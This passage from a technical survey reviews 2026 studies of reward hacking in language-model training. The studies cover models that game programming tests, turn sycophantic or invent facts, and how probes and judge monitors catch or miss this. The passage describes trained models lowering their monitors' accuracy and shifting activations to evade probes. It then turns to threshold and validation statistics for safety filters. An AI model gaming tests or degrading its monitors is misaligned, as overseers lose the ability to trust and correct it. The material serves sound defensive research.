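The model could solve about 35% of the problems when gaming typically broke out. With the 90% monitor, a gamed answer therefore earned 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. Wong and colleagues give only these two values, but the same formulas work for the other monitors:

| Monitor | Recall | False alarms | Gamed answer | Honest attempt |
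|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge, before training | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe, before training | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

On these numbers, the judge should have discouraged gaming better than the 70% monitor did, because gamed and ungamed answers earned almost the same under the judge. But this assumes that the judge's recall stays constant. If it fell to 30%, a gamed answer would earn 2.6. Models trained against the real monitors did learn to lower the monitors' accuracy, but a simulated monitor's recall cannot fall in this way.

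Gaming earned more reward against the probe from the start. This is consistent with what happened in the probe runs, where gaming first spread through answers that the probe already missed. The model's activations changed in ways that lowered the probe's scores only after gaming had become common.

A second judge does not fully solve the problem. In three of the runs with Qwen3-235B as the monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points during training. Wong and colleagues gave the same answers to three judges that the model had never trained against, and those judges' accuracy fell by 34, 33 and 30 points. The confidence intervals are wide, from 12 to 48 points for the smallest drop, and stronger judges or better instructions might have done better. Even so, a developer who checks a trained model with a fresh judge should not assume that its errors are independent of the first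 judge's.

### Penalising or dropping flagged answers

With a heavier penalty of 6 points, a gamed answer would earn 0.44 against the probe, less than the 0.97 for an honest attempt. However, a heavier penalty also increases what the model gains when the monitor misses a gamed answer.

Wong and colleagues measured this pressure as the average size of the penalty divided by the rest of the reward, over the first 20 training steps, before gaming had begun. They varied it by changing the penalty's weight, the threshold and how they used the monitor's score. A proportional penalty grows with the score, so it lowers the reward for nearly every answer. A thresholded penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for flagged answers only. Dropping removes flagged answers from the calculation.

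They trained with GRPO, which makes the above-average answers in a group more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose a group has four answers, two honest and two gamed, and the monitor flags one of the gamed ones. The last two columns show how far each answer is from the average, before any rescaling:

| Answer | Original reward | With a penalty of 3 | With dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, fails the tests | 0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
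| Honest, passes the tests | 3.5 | +1.5 | +1 |
| Gamed, flagged | 3.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Gamed, missed | 3.5 | +1.5 | +1 |

The penalty discourages gaming by making the flagged answer less likely. But it also widens the gap between the flagged answer and the one the monitor misses to three points, from one point when flagged answers are dropped, so the model has more to gain from avoiding the flag.

In the experiments, runs with more pressure from the monitor were less likely to end in gaming (a correlation of −0.65). Half-weight penalties and thresholds with low recall did not reduce gaming at all, because the model could keep gaming the tests despite an occasional penalty. With a probe, more pressure also correlated with more drift, though more weakly (0.24). Drift means that the probe gave lower scores to the same text when the trained model processed it than when the original model did.

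The highest pressure, a proportional penalty at double weight, caused a different failure in which 40% of runs collapsed into answers that solved nothing but avoided the penalty. Wong and colleagues count this as gaming the monitor. In the collapsed run they describe in detail, nearly all the flags before the collapse were false alarms, so the model was losing reward for honest work. Collapses were rare overall (12 of 670 runs), and two of them had nothing to do with a monitor.

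In the probe runs, dropping flagged answers prevented drift but not gaming, because the model still learned from the gamed answers that the probe missed. With judges, dropping flagged answers worked no better than applying a penalty.

Gaming still took over in four of ten runs when the researchers used perfect labels to drop every answer that met their definition of gaming. The definition covered only answers that replaced the test function, passed the replacement and failed the real tests. Answers that replaced the function but also solved the problem stayed in the training data, as did those that failed even the replacement. The ones that solved the problem reinforced the habit of replacing tests. A developer who drops answers therefore needs a monitor that also catches behaviour close to gaming, even if it raises more false alarms.

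Strong suppression can also hide damage to the monitor. In one run with a low probe threshold, the probe initially flagged about 60% of answers, all of them honest. No gaming appeared during the run, and by the end the probe flagged almost nothing. But its recall on a stored set of gamed answers had fallen from 89% to 48%, so the lack of flags was no longer good evidence that gaming was absent.

### Improved designs

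A weaker monitor is enough when the training problems are easier. Honest attempts earn more reward on average than gaming once the monitor's recall exceeds 1 − s + f, where s is the share of problems the model can solve and f is the false alarm rate. With 10% false alarms, the monitor needs a recall above 75% if the model can solve 35% of the problems, but only above 50% if it can solve 60%. In the programming environment without a monitor, gaming took over in every run on the standard problems. On the easiest set, it took over in only 60% of runs and began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easiest set changed little, so the easier problems did not merely delay gaming.

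Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to the other two environments. They used easier problems and lower thresholds, which raised recall. They also replaced the judge with a more capable one and switched the probes from penalising to dropping. The table compares gaming with and without these changes:

| | Standard monitor | Improved monitor, change from unmonitored training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, probe | No reduction | −22.4 percentage points |
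| Medical questions, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | −86.2 |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | −9 |

Both improved monitors reduced sycophancy to the level seen in training without the loophole. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, and the judge did not lower it. In earlier tests, the medical probe at its new threshold flagged 75% of gamed answers, but also 48% of honest ones. The drop in performance was probably small because a false alarm now only removed an answer from training instead of penalising it.

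The same approach helped the biography probe much less. Its recall was 68% on examples collected beforehand but only about 30% on the hallucinations that emerged during training. Using easier problems and dropping flagged answers made its results slightly worse. For the biography judge, the lower threshold and the more capable model were both essential.

Suppressing hallucination did not fully restore the biographies' accuracy. The share of correct facts was 0.32 with the improved judge, compared with 0.11 without a monitor and 0.49 in training without the loophole. A developer who looked only at the environment's overall performance score, which adds up detail, correctness and quality, would have rejected the judge despite the gain in correctness. That score was higher without a monitor (1.46) than with the judge (1.25), because invented detail added more to the total than the errors took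 away.

These results also depended on thresholds that the researchers chose using labelled answers from the same environments. A developer facing an unknown loophole would not have such answers.

### Flat penalties with an exact detector

A penalty worked much better in *Countdown-Code*, an environment in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target but can also pass by editing the problem or the test file. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave an honest solution 1 point, a gamed one 1 − p and a failure 0. They tried penalties p of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had learned to game from earlier training data, about 1.2% of which was gamed. Further training without a penalty raised its gaming rate to 96%. All three penalties kept the rate below 20%, and the model kept getting better at solving the problems honestly.

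Larger penalties worked better, but even the smallest, p = 0.25, worked. A gamed answer still received a reward of 0.75 under that penalty, so honest attempts averaged a higher reward only if the model solved more than 75% of the problems. It could probably do this, since the same model solved about 78% after the researchers removed the gamed examples from its earlier training data.

Prompts that forbade tampering suppressed gaming faster than the penalties did, but the model stopped solving any problems under the stricter of the two prompts. The penalties also reduced gaming on programming tests outside the training environment. On one collection, HumanEval, the share of gamed answers among those that passed the visible tests fell from 38% to 15%.

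The detector in this environment made almost no errors, because gaming always involved changing a file, which a direct comparison with the originals could identify. The model therefore had almost no chance to find gaming that the detector missed, or to learn to avoid legitimate actions that it wrongly flagged.

### Internal monitors as rewards

A developer can use a probe in training in two ways. If its score only changes the reward, training changes which answers the model tends to give. If the developer adds the score to the training loss and lets gradients pass through the probe, training also changes the activations directly. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate the two effects. If c(y) is the probe's cost for answer y and π(y) is the probability that the model gives that answer, the gradient of the average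 cost is

average of [c(y) × ∇log π(y)] + average of [∇c(y)]

The first term makes answers with a high penalty less likely. The second lowers an answer's penalty without changing its text, which can make the probe classify a gamed answer as honest. Using the score only as a reward removes the second term.

In experiments with models of up to 32 billion parameters, the original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradient passed through its score. When gradients did pass through, the probe became much less accurate, even in runs that suppressed gaming. In most settings, a newly fitted linear probe could still detect the behaviour, so the information was still present but had moved.

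Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, found a similar contrast with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They built their monitor before the model had learned to game. A different language model wrote examples of honest and gamed solutions, and they trained the monitor on the activations that these texts produced in GPT-OSS-20B. They then kept the monitor fixed and used it to score each token, or piece of text, while GPT-OSS-20B trained on programming problems.

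Each flagged token was penalised 4 points, as many as a response earned for passing the tests. A response with at least 20 strongly flagged tokens also lost the reward for passing. In three runs with different seeds, gaming stayed near zero for 720 steps, twice as long as the training that had originally produced the gaming. The models solved more held-out problems without gaming than models trained without the monitor. A simple linear probe used in the same way did about as well. After training, both monitors still flagged nearly all of a stored set of gamed responses.

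Passing gradients through the monitor was much less successful. Gaming stayed low to the end in only two of 12 runs, which covered four monitors with three seeds each. After training, none of the monitors flagged any of the 278 stored gamed responses. In one version, though, a randomly chosen gamed token still scored above a randomly chosen honest one more than 99% of the time. The gamed tokens' scores had fallen below the old threshold, so a lower threshold might have restored detection.

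Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, prepared a detector for evasion in advance. They trained one model to earn high reward while avoiding detection, and trained the detector on that model's changing answers. They then froze the detector and used it to train a different model with the reward

R × A^γ

where R is the original reward, A is the estimated probability that the answer is genuine, and γ sets how severe the reduction is. With γ = 1, an answer that the detector considers 10% likely to be genuine keeps a tenth of its reward.

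With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered sycophancy from 67.6% under ordinary training to 36.4%, close to the 34.1% before training, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Gaming on programming tasks fell from 56.9% to 18.4%, still well above the 3.8% measured before training, and the model also solved slightly more problems.

### Steering at inference

A developer can also use a monitor without training the model against it. Thresholded steering changes the activations while the model is writing, and only when the monitor's score is high. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios through Representation Engineering*, used a version called activation capping. They found a direction v in the activations that separates passages where the model games from passages where it declines to. If h is the current activation and p its component along v, the method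 replaces h with

h − max(0, p − τ) × v

where τ is the threshold. With τ = 2, an activation with p = 5 moves back to 2, and one with p = 1 does not change. This is the score ceiling min(r, c) applied inside the model.

Meek and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks with corrupted tests, which the model could pass only by gaming. Without steering, it gamed them 27% of the time. Capping lowered this to 3% or less, without a significant loss on the original tasks. Written rules in the prompt did equally well, at 2%, although the researchers expect such rules to become less effective in long sessions. The capping thresholds did not transfer directly to tasks in ordinary language, so the researchers chose new thresholds on 91 examples and tested them on another 309.

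Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tried thresholded steering on a version of GPT-OSS-20B that had learned to game. Detected gaming fell from 37.5% to zero on 64 problems. The model kept all 12 of its honest solutions and gained two more, but more of its responses ended without an answer.

### Why the results differ

The more successful monitors were built with better information about the gaming they were meant to catch. Khalifa and colleagues knew that every exploit involved editing a file. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained their monitor on examples of the exploits available in the environment, whereas Wong and colleagues' standard probe was trained on general examples of deception.

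Wong and colleagues tested the value of such information with a programming probe trained on gamed answers from three earlier runs. The probe suppressed gaming both when they repeated those runs and when they used new seeds, though the test used somewhat easier problems, which may explain part of this success. The probe's scores did not drift on the repeated seeds, but on the new seeds they drifted as much as the standard probe's. Better examples can therefore help a monitor suppress gaming without ensuring that it stays accurate.

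This drift is harder to reconcile with the finding that probes mostly keep working when they affect only the reward. False alarms may be part of the reason. If a monitor flags only gamed answers, the penalty disappears once gaming stops, and the model gains nothing from lowering its scores further. If it also flags honest answers, the model can keep earning more reward by lowering its scores, as it did in the run where the probe initially flagged 60% of answers. In an extreme case of harm from false alarms, Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried a cruder monitor that also flagged ordinary text. The reward fell to zero, and the run stopped after 90 steps. Their main monitor also penalised individual tokens, which may have given the model more precise information about what to change than a penalty on the whole answer. None of these studies varied these factors one at a time, so the explanation remains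 tentative.

Capping involves no training, so it avoids the problem, but the model keeps its tendency to game the metric, and the monitor has to run whenever the model is in use.

Some of the difference may also come from how researchers counted gaming. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used fixed rules that recognised known exploits in the final answer and would have missed new kinds. When they had a language model review the responses from their steering experiment, it found some that simply returned the expected test outputs, including one that passed all the tests the researchers ran.

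## Choosing thresholds and other settings on validation data

Every defence described so far has settings to choose, such as a filter's threshold, the ceiling on a reward or the size of a penalty. Most of the monitors that Wong and colleagues first set to a 5% false-alarm rate did little against gaming. Some of them worked well after the team lowered the threshold and made other changes.

A developer can choose settings in seven steps:

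1. Write down how to measure harm and cost. For the chatbot, harm could be the share of returned answers that are unsafe, and cost the share of safe answers that the filter rejects.
2. Divide the data into training, validation and test sets, keeping near-duplicates together.
3. Train the defence on the training set only.
4. Run the whole system on the validation set at every candidate setting, and record harm and cost.
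5. Pick one setting by a rule written before anyone saw the results.
6. Lock that setting, along with the model version, the prompts and the number of drafts.
7. Run the locked system on the test set once, and report the result whatever it is.

A rule for choosing a setting is worth little if it is written after the sweep, because almost any setting is the best by some rule. A dated record lets outsiders check whether the rule came before the results. For *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept such a record of 107 predictions in their own repository. They reported the predictions that failed and identified the entries they had written only after the results existed.

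### Splitting by source

Splitting safety data at random is simple but often wrong, because collections of attacks contain many versions of the same text, and a random split puts some versions in training and others in the test. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a classifier that detects prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that an AI system will read. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on a randomly held-back tenth of the examples, but 70.1% of those examples shared their first 50 characters with a training example. When the researchers withheld three whole types of attack from training and tested mostly on those, accuracy was 75.5%.

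Removing repeated text doesn't fully solve the problem, because a classifier can also learn to recognise where a prompt came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and measured them by AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. The official test sets that came with some of the datasets did not reveal this drop (AUC 0.997), because they came from the same sources as the training data. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, and many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so the dataset often determined the label. However, the gap also appeared among the datasets that contained both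 kinds of prompt.

*ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) describes two checks to run before splitting the data. One counts the prompts in a source that share a run of 13 words with any other source of the same class. The other finds each prompt's nearest neighbour in those other sources and measures their similarity, which can catch paraphrases that share no long run of words. Exact matching alone misses some copies. Shire and Kim had removed every exact overlap between their sets and still found eight pairs that differed only in capitals or spacing.

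The data should be split by whatever will be new when the system is in use, with each such unit kept together. For driving data, that unit is usually the recorded drive, because neighbouring scenes from one drive look alike. For code it may be the repository, and for answers from a model trained against a monitor, it may be the training run. Splitting this way leaves fewer independent units. Fomin's benchmark has 105,000 prompts but fewer than 20 cases for measuring how a probe does on an unfamiliar dataset.

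Data can also leak when the developer uses the validation set to build part of the defence. *SECURE-AI* (2026), a study of cough detection, rejected recordings too far from a reference group of true coughs. The reference group came from the validation set, so the validation coughs were unusually close to it. The threshold that worked best on the validation set had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 82.0% there but 34.3% on the test set, because it rejected many real coughs in the test set.

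### Three rules for picking a threshold

Suppose a developer has 1,000 safe and 200 unsafe answers for validation and tries five thresholds for the chatbot's filter. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Threshold | False alarms (of 1,000) | False acceptances (of 200) | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10 (1%) | 60 (30%) | 69.9 |
| 0.80 | 20 (2%) | 36 (18%) | 55.8 |
| 0.90 | 50 (5%) | 16 (8%) | 65.5 |
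| 0.95 | 100 (10%) | 8 (4%) | 107.0 |
| 0.98 | 220 (22%) | 2 (1%) | 219.8 |

A developer who caps the false-alarm rate at 5% chooses the strictest threshold within that limit, 0.90. This rule is popular because it needs only safe examples, which are plentiful. But it doesn't limit the share of unsafe answers the filter lets through, which here would be 8%.

A developer can instead cap false acceptances. With a cap of 5%, the developer chooses the most lenient threshold that meets it, 0.95, and tolerates 10% false alarms. The validation data must include enough unsafe examples of the kinds that will occur in use.

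The weighted cost adds up both errors. If 1% of answers in use are unsafe and a false acceptance does 20 times the damage of a false alarm, the cost per 1,000 answers is

990 × (false-alarm rate) + 10 × 20 × (false-acceptance rate)

Total damage is lowest at a threshold of 0.80. If a false acceptance did 100 times the damage, the best threshold would be 0.90, and at 200 times it would be 0.95. The choice therefore depends on how common unsafe answers are in use and how bad each one is, which the validation counts don't measure.

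In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, with the heaviest weight on false alarms for ordinary, unrelated requests. False alarms can get the heaviest weight because attacks are rare. In the invented example, the false-alarm rate has a weight of 990 and the false-acceptance rate only 200, even though a false acceptance is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

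For severe harms, a cap is probably the better rule. Minimising a weighted sum of harm and false alarms allows any amount of harm if false alarms are weighted heavily enough, just as a penalty allows a violation that gains enough elsewhere. A cap can also show that the filter itself needs work, if every threshold that meets the cap causes too many false alarms.

Whichever rule the developer uses, the false-alarm rate depends on which safe cases go into it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) includes a real sweep. The thresholds come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The last row uses XSTest, a set of safe prompts worded to sound dangerous. These are the results for one of its fine-tuned monitors:

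| False alarms on WildChat | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on harmful requests the model had answered | 60% | 88% | 96% | 97% |
| False alarms on XSTest | 0.0% | 4.8% | 17.7% | 25.8% |

Increasing the allowed false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations from 1% to 10% raised recall by nine percentage points, but innocent questions about alarming subjects would have triggered five times as many false alarms.

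### What small samples can support

If a system's true failure rate is p, it gets through n independent cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean result still allows at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Cases, all clean | Highest true failure rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 179 | 1.7% |
| 299 | 1% |
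| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The second row matches the 179 validation prompts that Wachi and colleagues set aside. Even if none of the choices on those prompts were unsafe, a developer could not rule out an unsafe rate of one in 60. Sampling 256 responses to each prompt produces 45,824 responses, but they are not independent, because some prompts are much more likely than others to draw out an unsafe answer.

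The uncertainty is wider when the sample contains failures. In the invented sweep, the threshold of 0.95 let through 8 of 200 unsafe answers, or 4%, which is under the 5% cap, but the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 7%. If a stricter rule applied the cap to the upper limit, the developer would have to use 0.98 and reject 22% of safe answers, or collect more unsafe examples. If the observed rate stayed at 4%, bringing the upper limit under 5% would take well over a thousand unsafe examples.

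Published safety evaluations are often small. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) list studies that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. They calculate that 75 successful attacks in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate from 41.7% to 58.3%, and that no successful attacks on 40 prompts is compatible with a true rate as high as 7.2%. They add that the real uncertainty is larger because real-world prompts will differ from those in the benchmark. They also suggest that new datasets come with fixed development and test sets, so that researchers stop choosing their own subsets.

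False alarms are easier to pin down because safe examples are cheap. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a limit for a threshold set on m independent safe examples with a target rate q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true false-alarm rate is at most

q + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

For a 5% target and δ = 0.05, the limit is 14.6% with 200 examples and 9.3% with 1,000. Bringing it within one percentage point of the target takes about 18,400 examples. The limit is conservative, since the typical error with 200 examples is only about 1.5 points. It covers every threshold on the score at once, so a developer can sweep as many as they like. According to the paper, though, it doesn't limit the rate of missed unsafe cases.

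Some developers avoid choosing a rate and set the threshold at the highest score among the safe validation examples. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of systems that detect computer intrusions, explains why this is a poor idea. If the validation and test scores come from the same distribution, each of the N_val + 1 scores in question is equally likely to be the highest. A new safe case therefore exceeds the threshold with probability 1/(N_val + 1), and the expected number of false alarms among N_test safe cases is

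N_test / (N_val + 1)

The false-alarm rate can depend on the size of the validation set. In one system, choosing the threshold on only a sample of the validation day's data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464, even though the model and its test scores were the same.

### The cost of trying many settings

Suppose a developer tries 20 settings, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and tests each one on its own 60 cases. A given setting looks perfect with probability 0.95^60, or 4.6%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does is

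1 − (1 − 0.046)^20 = 0.61

So the developer will probably find a setting with a spotless record, although all of them fail one time in 20.

One remedy is to require more evidence for each setting. With 20 settings, dividing the permitted 5% chance of error by 20 gives 0.25%, and ruling out a 5% failure rate at that level takes 117 clean cases instead of 59. The requirement grows slowly with the number of settings, reaching only 194 cases for 1,000 settings.

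In practice, developers test all the settings on the same validation cases, so the results are related. If all 20 settings fail on the same cases, the sweep amounts to a single test, and the chance that at least one setting has a perfect record drops back to 4.6%. Thresholds on one score come close to this because any unsafe answer that passes a strict threshold also passes a looser one, so some threshold looks perfect only if the strictest does. Separately trained monitors differ more, and their chance will usually fall between 4.6% and 61%. The requirement of 117 clean cases is valid in all these situations because it is based on the sum of the individual chances of error, but it is stricter than necessary when the settings behave alike.

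Testing every setting on the same cases makes comparisons more precise, since no setting gets an easier set than another. But if the validation set happens to contain few hard cases, all the settings look better than they are. Comparing them with each other will not reveal this, but fresh test data can. Once the developer has locked a single setting, 59 test cases without a failure are enough to rule out a 5% failure rate, however many settings the developer tried before, provided that nobody has already used those cases.

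Random seeds are settings too. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested MTK, a published detector of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Its released code came with one seed for each of four language models. The researchers ran 50 seeds per model, and the released seed ranked first by average AUC for three models and second for the fourth. They do not speculate about the reason, but a new seed would probably have done worse. Choosing among seeds can still produce a real improvement. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes with many seeds and kept those that did best on validation data, and these also did better on the test data, which contained none of the same prompts.

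### Three examples from practice

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, built a guardrail that compares a text with stored examples of safe and unsafe texts. They made the stored examples from 85% of each training set, fixed the threshold using the other 15%, and did not use the test sets until the end. For the paper's second version, they reran every experiment this way. They withdrew one table because they could not trace its numbers to any experiment, and softened a claim about resistance to noise. They also tested rival guardrails on the same test sets; in the first version, they had quoted averages from other papers.

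Across 35 combinations of two other settings, the AUC varied by less than 0.012. This is smaller than the width of the 95% confidence interval for a single setting (0.947 to 0.967), so tuning them could neither improve the AUC much nor inflate it much by chance. The choice of threshold is less reliable. For jailbreaks, only 95 unsafe examples were available to build the reference. If both classes were split in the same proportions, about 17 unsafe examples were left for validation, and catching all 17 would still be consistent with a true miss rate of 16%.

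When the safety metric is a language-model judge, the developer also has to decide whether the judge is good enough to use. Wen and colleagues ran a pilot in which two graduate students graded 100 teaching plans, and set minimum levels of agreement in advance. Cohen's κ between judge and humans had to reach 0.65. This measure corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

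The correction for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is rare. Suppose a judge and a human each call 90% of answers safe and agree on 90% of them. By chance they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so κ is 0.08/0.18 = 0.44, and the judge would fail.

Wen and colleagues also required an intraclass correlation of at least 0.7 between raters and a Krippendorff's α of at least 0.5 between judge models from different families. The α threshold is low, since Krippendorff suggested 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. A pilot of 100 is also too small to reveal much about rare errors, and nobody had optimised its plans to please the judges. Wen and colleagues addressed the risk of such optimisation separately, by keeping the judges out of the training reward.

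The driving benchmark NAVSIM has no standard validation set, and *S2Planner* chose among saved versions of its planner by PDM score on the test set. The paper now discloses this and describes its score of 0.880 as exploratory. An established planner, DiffusionDrive, scored almost the same (0.881), and the paper draws no conclusion about which is better. Its corrected protocol is to split a validation set from the training data, keeping each recorded drive entirely in one part or the other, make every choice on that set, freeze the planner and run the test once. Following this protocol now on the same benchmark would not make the result independent, because the earlier test scores have already shaped the design. An independent result would require scenes that have played no part in the project.

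### Thresholds that fail on new data

All the calculations above assume that the validation data resemble the deployment data. Several studies from 2026 measured what happens when this assumption fails.

Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds of several jailbreak detectors to a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. When they then tested the detectors on harmless prompts from real users, one detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of them, depending on the language model. Calibrating on equally small samples of real users' prompts gave lower rates, so the small number of calibration prompts was not the cause.

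Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5%, but it also lowered recall, much of which had depended on the excess false alarms. With Llama-2, average recall over 12 families of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Against one family, which adds a specially built string to the end of a request, recall was only 11.4%, even though the detector's AUC for that family was 0.94. The scores of these attack prompts were bunched just under the threshold, and a slightly lower threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 7.6% instead of 5.4%, would have caught all of them. A developer who checks only AUC, or only average recall, would miss the low recall on this family.

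*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a text-similarity guardrail for AI agents. Its threshold raised no false alarms on 192 calibration replies from each of two models. By the formula for thresholds set at the highest validation score, about one false alarm would be expected in 192 new replies. But on new request templates and document formats, the guardrail flagged 15 legitimate replies from one model and 69 from the other. The stricter threshold had also cut the real problems it detected for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1, so calibration lost nearly all the recall without keeping the false-alarm rate low.

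A new threshold can fix the false-alarm rate without making the monitor useful. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) moved safety probes for two image-and-text models from one dataset to another. On the new dataset, thresholds meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate gave an average of 35% for one model and 34% for the other. Resetting the threshold on harmless examples from the new dataset met the target in all eight configurations for each model, but average recall was then 13% and 7%. The best possible threshold gave almost the same recall, so the fault was in the probes' scores.

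A threshold can also become miscalibrated when the data stays the same but the model changes. Shire and Kim fitted probes to the activations of public language models, set each threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate, and then replaced the model with a later version. In 11 of 18 cases the false-alarm rate at least doubled or halved. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another case the threshold became too strict, and recall fell from 74% to 37%. AUC never changed by more than 0.006.

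AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change when all the scores shift by the same amount. The false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold does change. If harmless prompts have normally distributed scores, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If every score then rises by one standard deviation, the same threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 9%.

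Shire and Kim corrected the false positive rate by scoring 1,000 saved harmless prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold. This brought the rate to within 2% of its target in all nine cases of their first experiment. Recall at the reset threshold depends on the new model. In the case where the false positive rate had risen most, recall was 35% after the reset, compared with 40% before the update. A developer can reset the threshold this way after every model update without any new labels.

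It is better to find out before release whether a threshold will transfer. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes Gate AI, an evaluation that removes duplicates across datasets, fixes one threshold with a low false-alarm rate, and tests it on whole datasets left out of the development data.

### Adding the optimised system's own outputs

A validation set collected before optimisation contains ordinary outputs, not the high-scoring errors that search and training find. For defences against gaming, this is the most important difference between validation data and real use.

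The effect on a setting can be large. Wong and colleagues' hallucination probe had a recall of 68% before training but about 30% during it. Suppose gaming gains 1 point and the developer sets a penalty of 2 points for flagged answers. At a recall of 68%, a gamed answer loses 0.36 points on average, so the penalty looks sufficient, but at 30% it gains 0.40 points, so the penalty is too small.

If the system searches at test time, the developer can run the search with all N drafts on every validation prompt and label the answer it returns at each candidate setting. This requires at most one label per prompt per setting, and fewer when several settings return the same answer.

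Tuning a defence for use during training takes more work. The developer has to run short training runs against it, with several settings and seeds, and label answers sampled throughout each run. The sample must include answers that the monitor passed, since the flagged ones don't show what it missed. It makes sense to oversample answers with unusually high rewards or scores near the threshold, as long as the developer corrects for this when estimating overall rates. All the answers from one run belong in the same part of the split. A model that has found an exploit may repeat it thousands of times, and those copies provide little more information than a single example.

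Training also shifts the scores of honest answers, so a threshold set on the original model's honest answers may be wrong before any gaming begins. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a model for just 25 steps on a dataset meant to make it safer. At the worst-affected layer, the false-alarm rate of a frozen probe rose to 21 times its target. With the same number of steps on general instructions, the rate reached at most 1.6 times its target.

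Adding some of the collected gamed outputs to the defence itself can strengthen it against one exploit but weaken it against others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious examples that MTK uses for comparison with examples of the suffix attack it had been missing. With Llama-3, recall on that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other 11 families fell from 79% to 73%. With Mistral, recall on the suffix attack also fell, and average recall on the other families fell from 47% to 10%. After such a change, the developer has to repeat the sweep and check each kind of gaming separately.

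Kramár and colleagues used only short, single requests for validation and kept the hardest cases for the test set, which added long documents, conversations, known jailbreaks and attacks generated by an automated search. They did this so that no threshold would be tuned to the test distribution. This makes the test results more believable, but the thresholds were chosen without any evidence from optimised attacks, and they report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. With enough data, a developer could put some attack searches in validation and keep different ones for the test.

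Changing a setting also changes what the system produces. Outputs collected under a threshold of 0.90 show how a model games that threshold, but the model may game a threshold of 0.95 differently. The developer must therefore collect new outputs at the chosen setting and repeat the sweep until the chosen setting stops changing. Each round adds to the number of settings tried. The final test then needs a new training run or search at the locked setting, on prompts that none of the earlier rounds used.

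## What a held-out safety test can guarantee

Running a locked system once on fresh test data gives an estimate of how often it fails. Some methods go further and allow release only if held-out data show, at a stated level of confidence, that the system's harm is within a set limit. The guarantee depends on what the data measure and how the developer has used them.

### The Seldonian design

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed a class of algorithms that they called Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a function g that measures undesirable behaviour, with values above 0 counting as unacceptable, and a tolerated probability of failure δ. If a(D) is the system that algorithm a produces from data D, the algorithm must satisfy

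Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Seldonian algorithms typically train a candidate on one part of the data and use the rest to compute an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is 0 or lower, they return the candidate. Otherwise they return "no solution found", which counts as safe because the developer can keep the existing system.

One common bound comes from Student's t-test. For m test answers whose harm scores have average z and standard deviation s, it is

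U = z + t × s/√m

where t depends on δ and m. Suppose a candidate's scores average −0.30 with a standard deviation of 2, and the limit is 0:

| Test answers | δ | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | +0.07 | No solution found |
| 100 | 10% | −0.04 | Candidate returned |
| 100 | 1% | +0.17 | No solution found |
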